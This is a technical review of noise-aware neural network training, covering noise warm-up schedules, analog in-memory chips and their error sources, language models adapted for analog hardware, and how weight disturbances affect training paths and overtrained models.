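Strong noise may do harm at the beginning of training even if it is useful at the end. Jacobson and colleagues found that gradients were smaller with RWP than with ordinary training, and much smaller still with SAM. They argue that a strong disturbance quickly drives the weights into a flat region, where small gradients slow training before it has found weights with a low loss. This effect, which they call the flatness-induced vanishing gradient, does the most harm early, when the gradients are smallest and the step size is largest.

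They therefore started with no noise and raised it to a maximum, σ_max, over a warm-up of T steps. They tried two schedules for the variance:

quadratic: σ_t² = σ_max² · (t/T)²

linear: σ_t² = σ_max² · (t/T)

The schedules are named for how the variance grows. Under the quadratic schedule, σ rises at a constant rate, reaching a quarter of its maximum after a quarter of the warm-up. Under the linear schedule, it reaches half its maximum in the same time. The table gives the best CIFAR-100 result for each method.

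| Method | σ_test = 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWP, constant | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| RWP, quadratic | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM, constant | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| SAM, quadratic | 79.5% | 77.1% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

The gain is largest at σ_test = 0.07, with 3.9 points for RWP and 6.6 for SAM. The linear schedule also beat constant noise, but for RWP it reached only 62.2% there. (An appendix gives the quadratic RWP result as 65.6% instead of 65.3%, with identical spreads, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

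Part of RWP's 3.9-point gain may come from stronger noise at the end of training rather than the gradual start. The best quadratic schedule rose to σ_max = 0.10, while the published results for constant noise stop at 0.08, where accuracy at σ_test = 0.07 was still rising as training noise increased. The best schedule that rose to 0.08 reached 63.3%, 2.0 points more than constant noise of 0.08.

Tiny-ImageNet allows a fairer comparison because training noise ended at 0.08 with both methods. At σ_test = 0.05, raising the noise gradually instead of keeping it constant improved accuracy from 54.3% to 56.3% on the test images and from 68.5% to 75.9% on the training images. Stronger constant noise had lowered accuracy on the training images, so the gradual start must help in a different way, by letting training find a better solution to the noisy task. The evidence is stronger for SAM: on CIFAR-100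 at σ_test = 0.07, a network trained with ρ = 0.8 throughout scored 19.0%, while one whose ρ rose to 0.8 scored 59.7%.

These results show that starting with less noise helps, but not that small gradients are the reason. A more direct test would keep the noise constant and take larger steps early in training to make up for the smaller gradients.

Murray and Edwards used the opposite schedule in 1992, with the strongest noise at the start. Jacobson and colleagues compared rising noise only with constant noise, so their results do not show whether it would also beat falling noise on the same network. The early peak suggests a risk in falling noise for networks like ResNet-18, because that schedule reduces the noise just when tolerance would otherwise decline.

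The idea of raising the noise during training predates 2026. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* cites 2021 work by Bernhard Klein and colleagues, who had success with slowly increasing noise when they retrained networks for analog hardware. Li and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs for SAM instead assumed a disturbance that shrinks during training, which makes it easier to settle at a minimum, although researchers do not shrink it in practice.

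*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives further support for late disturbances. Networks trained normally and switched to SAM for only the last few epochs generalised nearly as well as those trained with SAM from the start, and their solutions were nearly as flat. According to the paper's analysis, SAM first leaves the minimum that ordinary training found, then quickly settles in a flatter one within the same valley. The experiments measured clean accuracy, so they do not show that a few late epochs would also make a network tolerate strong weight noise. In the Sandia experiments, the best warm-up for RWP took more than half of the training run, and the noise then stayed at its maximum until the end.

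### Two simulated memory devices

Finally, Jacobson and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator of analog hardware. They modelled the errors made when a chip writes weights into two kinds of memory. Resistive memory (RRAM) stores a weight as the electrical resistance of a material, and SONOS flash memory stores it as trapped charge. In both, the size of the error depends on the weight's value, unlike the size of the training noise. The overall error was about ten times as large for RRAM as for SONOS.

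| Training method | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| SAM, best constant ρ | 68.4% | 80.3% |
| SAM, quadratic schedule | 66.2% | 80.8% |
| RWP, best constant σ | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| RWP, quadratic schedule | 74.3% | 78.9% |

As in the tests with Gaussian noise, RWP worked best for large errors, here those of RRAM, and SAM worked best for small ones, those of SONOS. The rising schedule mattered less than it did with Gaussian noise. It added 0.4 points to the best RWP result on RRAM, which is within the margin of error, and SAM did worse on RRAM with the schedule than without it.

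The ordinary network was as accurate on simulated SONOS as it was without noise, so there was no loss of accuracy for training noise to prevent. RWP slightly reduced accuracy on that device, while SAM helped because it improves clean accuracy. Whether an engineer should train with noise therefore depends first on the size of the actual chip's errors.

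## Analog chips, where the noise is physical

The Sandia team simulated memory devices for analog in-memory computing, in which a chip multiplies inside the memory that holds the weights. An ordinary processor has to fetch the weights from a separate memory before it can multiply, which sets a minimum on the energy it uses.

Each device in the memory stores a weight as a conductance, which is how easily the device lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the devices in a column add up. If inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts are applied to conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, the column delivers 1 + 4 = 5 microamperes, which is the weighted sum for one unit of a network.

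Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, used two devices for each weight and subtracted one current from the other, because a conductance cannot be negative. They scaled each layer so that its largest weight, W_max, matched the largest conductance they could program reliably, G_max:

G = W · G_max / W_max + δG

The conductance error, δG, is estimated at 1–10% of the intended conductance in existing devices. Because the weights in a layer or channel share a scale, engineers usually set the training noise as a fraction of the largest weight in that layer or channel.

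### Programming error, read noise and drift

Programming error arises when the chip writes a weight. The circuit adjusts the device, measures it and adjusts it again, but some error remains. This remaining error amounts to a single noise draw that stays the same until the chip is rewritten. Read noise comes from fluctuations in the devices and circuits and changes from one use to the next. Drift is a gradual change in conductance after writing.

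Suppose a chip should store 0.50 but stores 0.54, and each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. Four readings might give 0.57, 0.51, 0.55 and 0.53. Their mean is 0.54, so averaging has recovered the stored value but not the intended one. If σ_p is the typical programming error and σ_r the read noise, the typical error after n independent readings is

√(σ_p² + σ_r²/n)

With both at 0.04, this is 0.057 for one reading, 0.045 after averaging four and 0.041 after averaging sixteen. It never falls below 0.04, however many readings are averaged. Real read noise also has slow components, so readings taken close together share part of their error and averaging them helps less than the formula implies.

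A simulation should draw programming error once per simulated chip and keep it for the whole test, but draw read noise again for every input. If a classifier answers each image once, both methods give the same average accuracy over many draws. However, fixed errors make some chips better than others, while fresh noise for each image keeps every chip close to the average. The three-point spread between noise draws that Jacobson and colleagues found at σ = 0.03 is therefore a spread between chips only if the noise represents programming error.

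Drift is strongest in phase-change memory, which stores a weight in a material that is partly crystalline and partly glassy. Its conductance falls according to

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Joshi and colleagues measured an average drift exponent ν of about 0.06. At that rate, a device loses about 20% of its conductance in 1,000 seconds and 39% in a day, counting from 25 seconds after programming. If every device drifted at the same rate, the chip could undo the loss by multiplying each layer's output by one number. But a device with ν = 0.05 keeps 67% of its conductance after a day, and one with ν = 0.07 keeps 57%. After a common correction, the first is about 8% too high and the second about 8% too low, so the variation in drift acts as weight noise that grows with time.

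### Image classifiers on phase-change memory

Joshi and colleagues used Murray and Edwards's method on much larger networks. They programmed 10,000 devices to each of 11 conductance levels and measured the spread. The median standard deviation was 0.94 microsiemens, or 3.8% of the maximum conductance of 25 microsiemens. They then took a network that had already learned the task without noise and trained it further with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation was 3.8% of each layer's largest weight. They clipped the weights after every update, and in the smaller of their two networks the limit was two standard deviations of the weights.

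Their training rule differs slightly from random weight perturbation. It uses the noisy weights to compute the outputs and the clean weights to carry the error back through the layers. In the earlier chain of two one-weight neurons, this removes part of the penalty. On average, the noise still pulls the second weight towards smaller values but doesn't change the first weight's update. Joshi and colleagues found that using the noisy weights for both steps did not improve results further.

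In the main experiment, the 361,722 weights of a ResNet-32 were written to a prototype chip and read back over a day. The baseline accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured in software without noise, was 93.87%.

| Correction for drift | Time since programming | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None needed yet | 25 seconds | 93.75% |
| None | about 1,000 seconds | 10%, the same as guessing |
| One scaling factor per layer | 1 day | above 92.6% |
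| Recalculated batch-normalisation statistics | 1 day | above 93.5% |

The repair in the last row, which needed 2,600 training images each time, is the same kind that Merolla and colleagues used before their noise test. The second row shows that noise-aware training alone could not have kept the accuracy up for a day.

To find out what training noise contributed, Joshi and colleagues simulated the transfer to the chip using the measured spreads. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with noise lost less than 0.2 points of accuracy. One trained with 4-bit weights lost more than a point, and one trained without precautions lost even more. On ImageNet, training noise raised a ResNet-34's accuracy after transfer by about 6 points, to 71.6%. With the first and last layers kept digital and the statistics recalculated regularly, the simulated accuracy was still above 71% after a year.

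The chip in this experiment stored the weights, but software did the multiplications. The accuracies measured over a day therefore reflect real programming error and drift, but not all the errors that the analog circuits would add while computing.

In 2023, Malte Rasch and colleagues extended hardware-aware training to more kinds of network, including recurrent networks and small Transformers that classify text rather than generate it. Their method became a standard comparison, and *ABNAT* uses it as the baseline for training with noise. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues objected that this line of work had tested on few benchmarks or left out the hard ones.

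### Retraining a language model for analog hardware

Büchel and colleagues adapted the chat models Phi-3-mini (more than 3 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B. They did not have the original training data, so they had each model generate 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained a noisy copy of each model to match the original's probabilities for each next token, a technique called distillation. In a smaller trial, training on the generated text without those probabilities lowered the average score by 8 points.

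At each step, the program added Gaussian noise to the weights, with a σ of 2–3% of the largest weight in each channel. As in Joshi's method, only the forward computation used the noisy weights. The program also rounded the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits, to imitate the chip's converters, and clipped the weights after every update. Training on 96 older graphics processors took about 230 hours for Phi-3-mini and 90 hours for Llama, or roughly 22,000 and 8,600 processor-hours. The 20 billion tokens were less than 1% of what the original models had trained on.

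Büchel and colleagues tested the models with programming error simulated from measurements of a 64-core phase-change chip, and averaged the scores across nine benchmarks. They used ten random draws of the noise for the noisy tests.

| Training | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, chip noise | Llama, no noise | Llama, chip noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 35.7% |
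| Trained with 4-bit rounding | 65.7% | 60.6% | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| Analog foundation model | 68.4% | 66.2% | 43.2% | 40.9% |

The adapted Phi-3-mini scored 3.8 points lower on the noisy chip than the original digital model. Adaptation accounted for 1.6 of those points and noise for 2.2. The adapted Llama lost 4.6 points, about half from adaptation and half from noise. Both models' losses are roughly half of what the original models lost under the same noise.

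The average understates the losses on tasks that need several correct steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini scored 79.9% in digital form and 71.4% after adaptation with chip noise, and Llama fell from 45.8% to 30.8%. On some multiple-choice tests, scores started close to chance and could not fall far. The original Llama scored 33.2% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, so its fall to 26.5% under noise removed most of its advantage over guessing.

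As in the Sandia experiments, training with noise also made accuracy vary less between simulated chips. For Phi-3-mini, the standard deviation of GSM8K accuracy across noise draws fell from 8.1 points to 1.0.

Clipping contributed more to this tolerance than noise did, although the two together worked best. As in Merolla's clipped networks, lowering the largest weight reduces the noise. If a typical weight is 20% of the largest, an error of 3% of the largest is 15% of the typical weight. Halving the largest weight while the typical weight stays the same reduces that to 7.5%. Büchel and colleagues saw no improvement in clean accuracy from training noise, unlike some earlier researchers.

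They also tested whether it matters when the noise is introduced. With RoBERTa, a Transformer for classifying text, they compared adding noise only during fine-tuning with starting earlier, in an additional round of general training. Under chip noise, the average over eight tasks was 83.3% with the late start and 85.2% with the early start, compared with 86.0% for the digital model. One small task accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two starts, and the early start also involved more training, so the evidence for starting early is weak.

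Most of this work concerns small models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier studies of noise in analog language models, including Büchel's, used models with 1–3 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts models it studies are much larger.

### Protecting attention, and adapting without full retraining

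Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that a Transformer's query, key and value weights, which determine what the model attends to, were the most sensitive to analog noise. This fits *ABNAT*'s aim of preserving the clean model's attention patterns. In its simulations with a small image Transformer on CIFAR-100, noise of σ = 0.20 lowered accuracy to 2.1% without noise-aware training. Ordinary training with noise raised it to 58.9%, and preserving the attention patterns raised it to 70.1%. When tested without noise, the network trained with *ABNAT*'s method at σ = 0.20 scored 79.3%, against 69.6% for ordinary noise training.

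The results for language are much less useful in practice. At the same σ, keeping the attention patterns lowered the perplexity of the language model Pythia-2.8B by 60%, from 2,330 to 941, but the model was still unusable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 941 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 941 equally likely tokens.

The σ in *ABNAT* is not comparable with the 2–3% in *Analog Foundation Models* either. The chip simulated in *ABNAT* stores each of a weight's eight bits in a separate device and adds noise in proportion to each bit's value. A weight of 128 has one nonzero bit, so σ = 0.20 gives it an error of 20%. A weight of 127 has seven nonzero bits, whose independent errors partly cancel, so its error is about 12%.

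Retraining every weight takes a lot of computation, so some engineers leave the analog weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called adapters. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) keeps the adapters outside the analog arrays. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the adapters on the analog arrays too, again in simulation. Most of the noise they simulated was in the inputs to each layer, not in the weights. The noise lowered Llama-3-8B's score on general-knowledge questions from 46.8 to 24.5 out of 100. Rescaling the largest inputs and sending a few of them through a protected path raised it to 43.6.

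Li, Wu and Chen also had to deal with coarse programming. Each adapter weight could change only in steps of a hundredth of its range, and most training updates are smaller than that. If the step is 0.02 and the updates are 0.005, none of them changes the weight. Their program therefore adds up the small updates digitally until they make a whole step. Without this accumulation, and with no input noise, two optimisers both ended at exactly 35.5, which suggests that the adapter had learned nothing.

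### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and never revise earlier ones. If noise causes a wrong token, every later token depends on that mistake. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested whether this makes diffusion models more tolerant of noisy weights.

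Their noise was proportional to each weight. They drew it once per simulated chip and kept it through every round and question, so it represents programming error. They then ran the multiplications in the Transformer layers on 16 flash-memory chips and everything else on digital processors. They used these tests to estimate the largest σ at which each model stayed within 2% of its digital performance.

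| Size | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 125 million weights | 0.28 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 |

This is the basis for their claim that diffusion models withstand 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. They call the 2% thresholds provisional. The two smaller pairs, the only ones with matched training, support a range of 1.4 to 2.1. The factor of 3 comes from comparing LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as LLaDA-8B. The small models were scored by loss and the large ones by accuracy on GSM8K, so the rows are not comparable.

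At σ = 0.15, Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, and LLaDA's fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. LLaDA, the diffusion model, lost less accuracy and also scored higher at that noise level. In the two matched pairs, the autoregressive model still had the lower loss at the same noise level because it had started with a lower one.

Averaging does not seem to explain this result. A fixed error map cannot average out over many rounds the way read noise does over many readings, and the models did not do systematically better when Feng and colleagues drew new noise for every round. The timing of decisions explains more. When they forced the 45-million-weight model to decide on one token eight rounds after the start instead of at the start, the share of mismatches afterwards fell from 84% to 27%. They take this as evidence that waiting for more context limits the spread of errors, but they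 do not claim that it is the only cause.

LLaDA needs more time and energy to tolerate the noise. At σ = 0.15, it lost 40% of its digital accuracy with 64 rounds and 4% with 512, but with 512 rounds each answer took 5.6 seconds instead of 0.7 and used nearly eight times the energy. Feng and colleagues don't report time or energy for the autoregressive models, so we can't tell from their figures which kind of model is more accurate for the same energy.

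### Gaussian noise and measured errors

Engineers use the accuracy lost in these simulations to estimate how a particular device will perform. The estimate is valid only if the simulated noise matches the errors measured on that device, and Gaussian noise with one σ per layer often doesn't match them.

The adapter study from 2024 trained Llama 3.1 8B with Gaussian noise of 6.7% and tested it on HellaSwag. Accuracy was 78.9% without noise, 67.7% with Gaussian noise of 6.7%, and 76.2% with a model of phase-change devices before any drift. The device model reduced accuracy about as much as Gaussian noise of 3.3%. Using the 6.7% test to predict the device model's effect would have given a loss of about 11 points instead of 3.

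Measured errors depend on the weight, as in the Sandia simulations. In the phase-change chip that Büchel and colleagues simulated, high conductances have larger errors than low ones. But the errors at low conductances do not shrink to zero, so small weights have larger errors relative to their size. Joshi and colleagues found that their ImageNet network did better with the measured spreads than with uniform noise of 3.8%. They suggested that many of its weights had low conductances, where the errors were below the median.

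Feng and colleagues fitted a noise model to errors measured on their flash chips. For each weight w, the standard deviation is k|w| + b, so part of the noise grows with the weight and part is constant. They compared the resulting errors in the chip's outputs with the measured ones by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. It was 0.003 for the fitted model and 0.246 for an unfitted Gaussian. The unfitted Gaussian may have scored worse only because its width was wrong, since a width off by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 would give about the same divergence even if the shape were right. For their tests on ordinary processors, Feng and colleagues set b to zero, so the smallest weights received almost no noise.

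The chip's layout also changes the estimate. Large weight matrices must be split over several arrays, and each array can then use its own scale. In Büchel's simulations, this alone raised the original Phi-3-mini's accuracy under noise by 1.8 points. It made no difference to the adapted model, whose weights were already close together in size.

The noise used in training can be much cruder than the noise used in testing. Joshi and colleagues reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of training noise, including noise added only to the input images, and a broad range of noise strengths worked. But to reproduce how the chip's accuracy changed over a day, they needed a detailed model in which both noise and drift depended on time and on each device's conductance.

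## One disturbance in the middle of training

A network that receives noise only once, partway through training, can recover during the remaining steps. It may finish as accurate as it would have been without the noise, so its final accuracy may not show the noise's effect. Gül Sena Altıntaş, Devin Kwok and colleagues therefore asked in *The Butterfly Effect* whether training still arrives at the same solution.

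### Two copies of one network

The experimenters copy a network at step t, add noise of size σ to one copy and train both to the end in exactly the same way. They repeat this with other values of t and σ to find out how large a disturbance has to be at each stage of training to change the outcome.

Ordinary training is already random, because the program shuffles the training images and randomly shifts or flips them. Jonathan Frankle and three co-authors used this randomness as the disturbance in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). Their two copies saw differently shuffled data from step t onwards, so the disturbance continued until the end of training. Altıntaş and colleagues instead gave both copies the same images in the same order and made the hardware compute deterministically. Without added noise, the two copies finished identical, so any difference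 must come from the single disturbance.

σ is the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of the standard deviation of the network's starting weights, so σ = 0.01 means noise about 1% as large as those weights. In a unit with 288 inputs, for example, the starting weights have a standard deviation of √(2/288), or 0.083, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.00083. This scale stays fixed throughout training, so if the weights have doubled in size by step t, noise with σ = 0.01 is only 0.5% of their current size.

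Besides Gaussian noise, they tried a disturbance along a training gradient. They computed the gradient on a fresh batch of images and rescaled it to the same length as the Gaussian noise, so the disturbed copy had in effect taken one extra training step.

### The loss barrier

To compare the finished networks, Altıntaş and colleagues moved in a straight line from one set of weights, w, to the other, w′, and measured the training loss at 11 evenly spaced points. The loss barrier is the largest value of

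L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′)

for α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the weights are the average of the two networks' weights. If the two networks have losses of 0.12 and 0.14 and the average network has a loss of 1.63, the barrier is at least 1.63 − 0.13 = 1.50.

The chain of two one-weight neurons shows how networks that work equally well can have a barrier between them. Its output is w₂w₁x. With x = 1 and a target of 4, the weights (2, 2), (4, 1) and (−2, −2) all give a loss of zero, and they give the same output as each other for every x. The table gives the loss along two straight lines that start at (2, 2).

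| Share of the way | Loss towards (4, 1) | Loss towards (−2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.125 in one case and 8 on the line to (−2, −2), where both weights are zero at the halfway point and the network outputs zero. Weights between the two ends of the line affect the barrier but not the accuracy, which is measured only at the ends.

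Even when there is a barrier on the straight line, a curved path may have low loss. The weights can move from (2, 2) to (4, 1) at zero loss if their product stays at 4. Several researchers have suggested that such paths connect most or all of the good solutions of large networks. The straight line still matters for merging two models by averaging their weights, because the average lies on it. *Model Merging* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of a barrier, but measures the rise from the average loss of the two networks.

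Large networks can also have a barrier between them merely because their neurons are in a different order. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the output, but averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself mixes unrelated neurons. Altıntaş and colleagues used a matching program to align the neurons of their two copies as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. They also found that barriers were higher when the internal signals of the two networks differed more. They concluded that the copies had learned different functions, though they could not rule out that a better matching program would have lowered the barriers.

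### A single weight at the start, a tenth of the network later

The main experiment trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about a million weights in this version, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Noise with σ = 0.0001, added before the first step, was enough to create a large barrier. Altıntaş and colleagues then applied noise of this strength to only some of the weights, and eventually to just one, which still created a barrier. The change to that one weight was much smaller than the rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor repeats a calculation without deterministic settings. Two training runs with the same random seed can therefore end at different solutions on ordinary hardware.

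This sensitivity faded quickly. At step 125, after 0.5% of training, the same small disturbances led to much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only noise with σ = 0.1 produced any barrier, a thousand times the amount that was enough at the start. Weight growth can explain part of this change, but the weights would have had to grow a thousandfold to explain all of it.

In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues compare the two copies to friends who lose each other in fog while walking down a mountain. If they separate near the bottom, they end up close together, but if they separate near the top, they may come down on opposite sides.

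A short calculation makes the comparison more exact. Suppose the copies differ by a small amount d along a direction in which the loss has curvature H. After one training step of size γ, the difference is

(1 − γH) · d

With H = −1 and γ = 0.1, the disturbance grows by 10% per step, or about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. With positive curvature and small steps, it shrinks. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) cites earlier measurements in which the loss had strong negative curvature in some directions at the start of training, and most of this negative curvature soon disappeared. This is consistent with the rapid gain in stability.

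The calculation predicts exponential growth, but Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. The formula holds only while the copies are close together and the curvature changes little, so it may describe only the beginning of the separation.

Average test accuracy was between 88% and 90% in every training set-up and was unrelated to the height of the barrier. A barrier can be useful when the outputs of the two copies are averaged. The combined accuracy was higher for pairs whose internal signals differed more, presumably because such networks make different mistakes. The gain was small and did not appear in a larger image model, a Vision Transformer.

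### Random noise against a training gradient

At the start of training, Gaussian noise and the gradient disturbance both led to high barriers. Later in training, the networks withstood Gaussian noise better than a gradient disturbance of the same length.

A likely reason is that random noise spreads over all directions. In a network with a million weights, typically only a thousandth of a random disturbance's length lies along any given direction. If only ten directions matter, about 0.3% of its length lies along them. Frankle and colleagues cite measurements in which gradients soon came to lie mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most, so a gradient disturbance has far more of its length there. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in how far random and gradient disturbances had to move a network's weights to raise the loss.

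The result limits what we can learn from Gaussian noise about ordinary training, whose randomness comes from gradients. A network may return to the same solution after Gaussian noise is added to its weights but reach a different one when trained on different batches of images. Altıntaş and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiment with shuffled data and compared it with a single disturbance to the gradient, as large as the normal randomness in one training step. The single disturbance produced barriers no higher than those from continued shuffling.

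### Width, warm-up and step size

Altıntaş and colleagues made training more stable by using a wider and shallower network, ResNet-8, with a similar number of weights, and by lengthening the warm-up from 2% of training to 20%. Warm-up is the period at the start of training in which the step size rises from near zero to its full value. In the formula above, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the growth over 100 steps from 14,000-fold to less than threefold, which suggests why smaller early steps help. The two changes together worked better than either alone, but a disturbance before the first step still caused a barrier.

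Training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, was less stable than training with ordinary gradient descent. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while an appendix reports the opposite for both.

### Pretrained networks

Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned another task. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on one of the two CIFAR data sets and fine-tuned it on the other. The table gives results for the final pretrained checkpoint, disturbed at the start of fine-tuning. Distance is the length of the difference between the two final weight vectors.

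| Fine-tuning | σ | Distance | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.00001 | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.7 | 0.01 |

A disturbance a thousand times as large left the copies hardly any further apart. Even the smallest disturbance moved the weights to a different place, but both copies stayed in a region where the loss between them was low. Under the same fine-tuning procedure, a ResNet-50 with random starting weights had large loss barriers between its copies. A checkpoint saved after only 0.24% of pretraining also behaved much like a network trained from scratch, so the stability comes from the pretraining rather than the architecture.

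More pretraining sometimes raised the barriers. MultiBERT is a set of language models released with checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the checkpoint with 2 million steps of pretraining had higher barriers after fine-tuning than those with 20,000 or 200,000. Altıntaş and colleagues found the same tendency in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Outside language, a Vision Transformer with an additional round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it.

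They suspect that long pretraining overfits the model to its original data and makes it brittle. As support, they point out that the most heavily pretrained MultiBERT checkpoint was the least accurate on the two tasks before fine-tuning. On one of them, QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 52% and 54% for the other checkpoints. But QNLI has only two possible answers, so all three scores are close to guessing. The same checkpoint, though the least stable of the three, was the most accurate on QNLI after fine-tuning, with 91% against 89% and 84%.

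### An earlier experiment with sparse networks

Frankle and colleagues had already added Gaussian noise early in training in 2020, but they measured the final accuracy. They used sparse versions of ResNet-20, because a network with few weights loses accuracy more visibly when its early weights are wrong. To make a sparse network, they trained the full network, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, and reset the rest to their values at iteration 500 or 2,000. They repeated this until few weights remained. Then they disturbed the reset weights and trained the sparse network to the end.

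The noise was a multiple of the standard deviation of each layer's starting weights. At iteration 500, the networks withstood noise of 0.5 to 1 standard deviations. With more noise, they did no better than sparse networks reset to their original starting weights, so the noise had erased the benefit of the first 500 iterations. At iteration 2,000, the networks withstood noise of up to 1 standard deviation, and some of the benefit remained at 2 standard deviations.

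These levels are far above the σ = 0.1 that caused a barrier in *The Butterfly Effect*, even when applied halfway through training. The networks and training set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that a disturbance far too small to make the solution worse can still lead training to a different one.

Frankle and colleagues also shuffled the weights and combined the signs from one iteration with the magnitudes from another. For each disturbance, including the Gaussian noise, they calculated the standard deviation of the changes in the weights and compared it with the final accuracy. Larger changes were associated with lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.67 at iteration 500 and −0.73 at iteration 2,000, so the size of a disturbance accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

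The combinations of signs and magnitudes fitted this pattern worst. When the networks kept their signs from iteration 500 but returned to their starting magnitudes, the changes had a standard deviation of only 0.042, yet accuracy fell to the level of the original starting weights. Shuffling weights of the same sign within each filter produced slightly larger changes, with a standard deviation of 0.049, but reduced accuracy less. Restoring the old magnitudes undoes part of what training had achieved, whereas random noise of the same size mostly points in other directions, so tolerance to Gaussian noise doesn't reliably predict tolerance to such a targeted change.

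### A stable path and a tolerant network

A stable training path is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trained network to tolerate test noise.

If a single weight w has the loss 50w², further training with small enough steps returns it to zero after any disturbance, so the barrier is always zero. Test noise with σ = 0.1 still adds 0.5 to the average loss. In the chain of two neurons, a large disturbance could send training from (2, 2) to (−2, −2), with a barrier of 8 between them, but the same test noise adds only about 0.04 to the average loss of either network.

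A network's tolerance of weight noise and the stability of its training path can even change in opposite directions during training. In the Sandia experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 worked best under strong weight noise at an early epoch and then became less tolerant. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the training path of their ResNet-20 kept becoming more stable. Part of that gain may come from the schedule, because after a late disturbance the copies have fewer steps in which to separate, and the steps get smaller as training proceeds. Having fewer and smaller steps left doesn't make the finished network better at working with noisy weights. Measuring how much noise a half-trained network tolerates requires evaluating the noisy checkpoint before any further training, as researchers have done with language models.

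## The same noise on early and late language-model checkpoints

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. A 2022 rule of thumb was to pretrain on about 20 tokens per weight, but Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Longer pretraining makes a model better at predicting text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues asked in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) whether it also makes the model easier to damage.

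### Six lengths of pretraining

The models had 15, 30 or 90 million weights and were pretrained on C4, a collection of web text. Each size was trained for six lengths, doubling from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Each length was a separate run in which the learning rate (the step size) fell to zero along a cosine curve. In a single long run, early checkpoints have a higher learning rate than late ones, so comparing them would mix the effect of the learning rate with the effect of the extra text.

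After training, they added Gaussian noise to all the weights and measured perplexity on new C4 text, without further training. σ was a multiple of the standard deviation of each layer's starting weights, the same scale as in *The Butterfly Effect*. The noise was therefore equally large for every training length, so the results include any effect of weight growth in the longer runs.

At a fixed σ, the noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, while clean perplexity kept falling with training. Noisy perplexity, which is clean perplexity plus the increase from noise, first fell and then rose as training got longer. With stronger noise, the rise began at a shorter training length.

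The perplexities in this table are invented to show how the U arises.

| Tokens (billions) | Clean | Damage, weak noise | Noisy, weak noise | Damage, strong noise | Noisy, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 2.0 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 34.0 | 0.8 | 34.8 | 3.5 | 37.5 |
| 16 | 30.0 | 1.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 | 36.0 |
| 32 | 27.5 | 2.0 | 29.5 | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| 64 | 26.0 | 3.2 | 29.2 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
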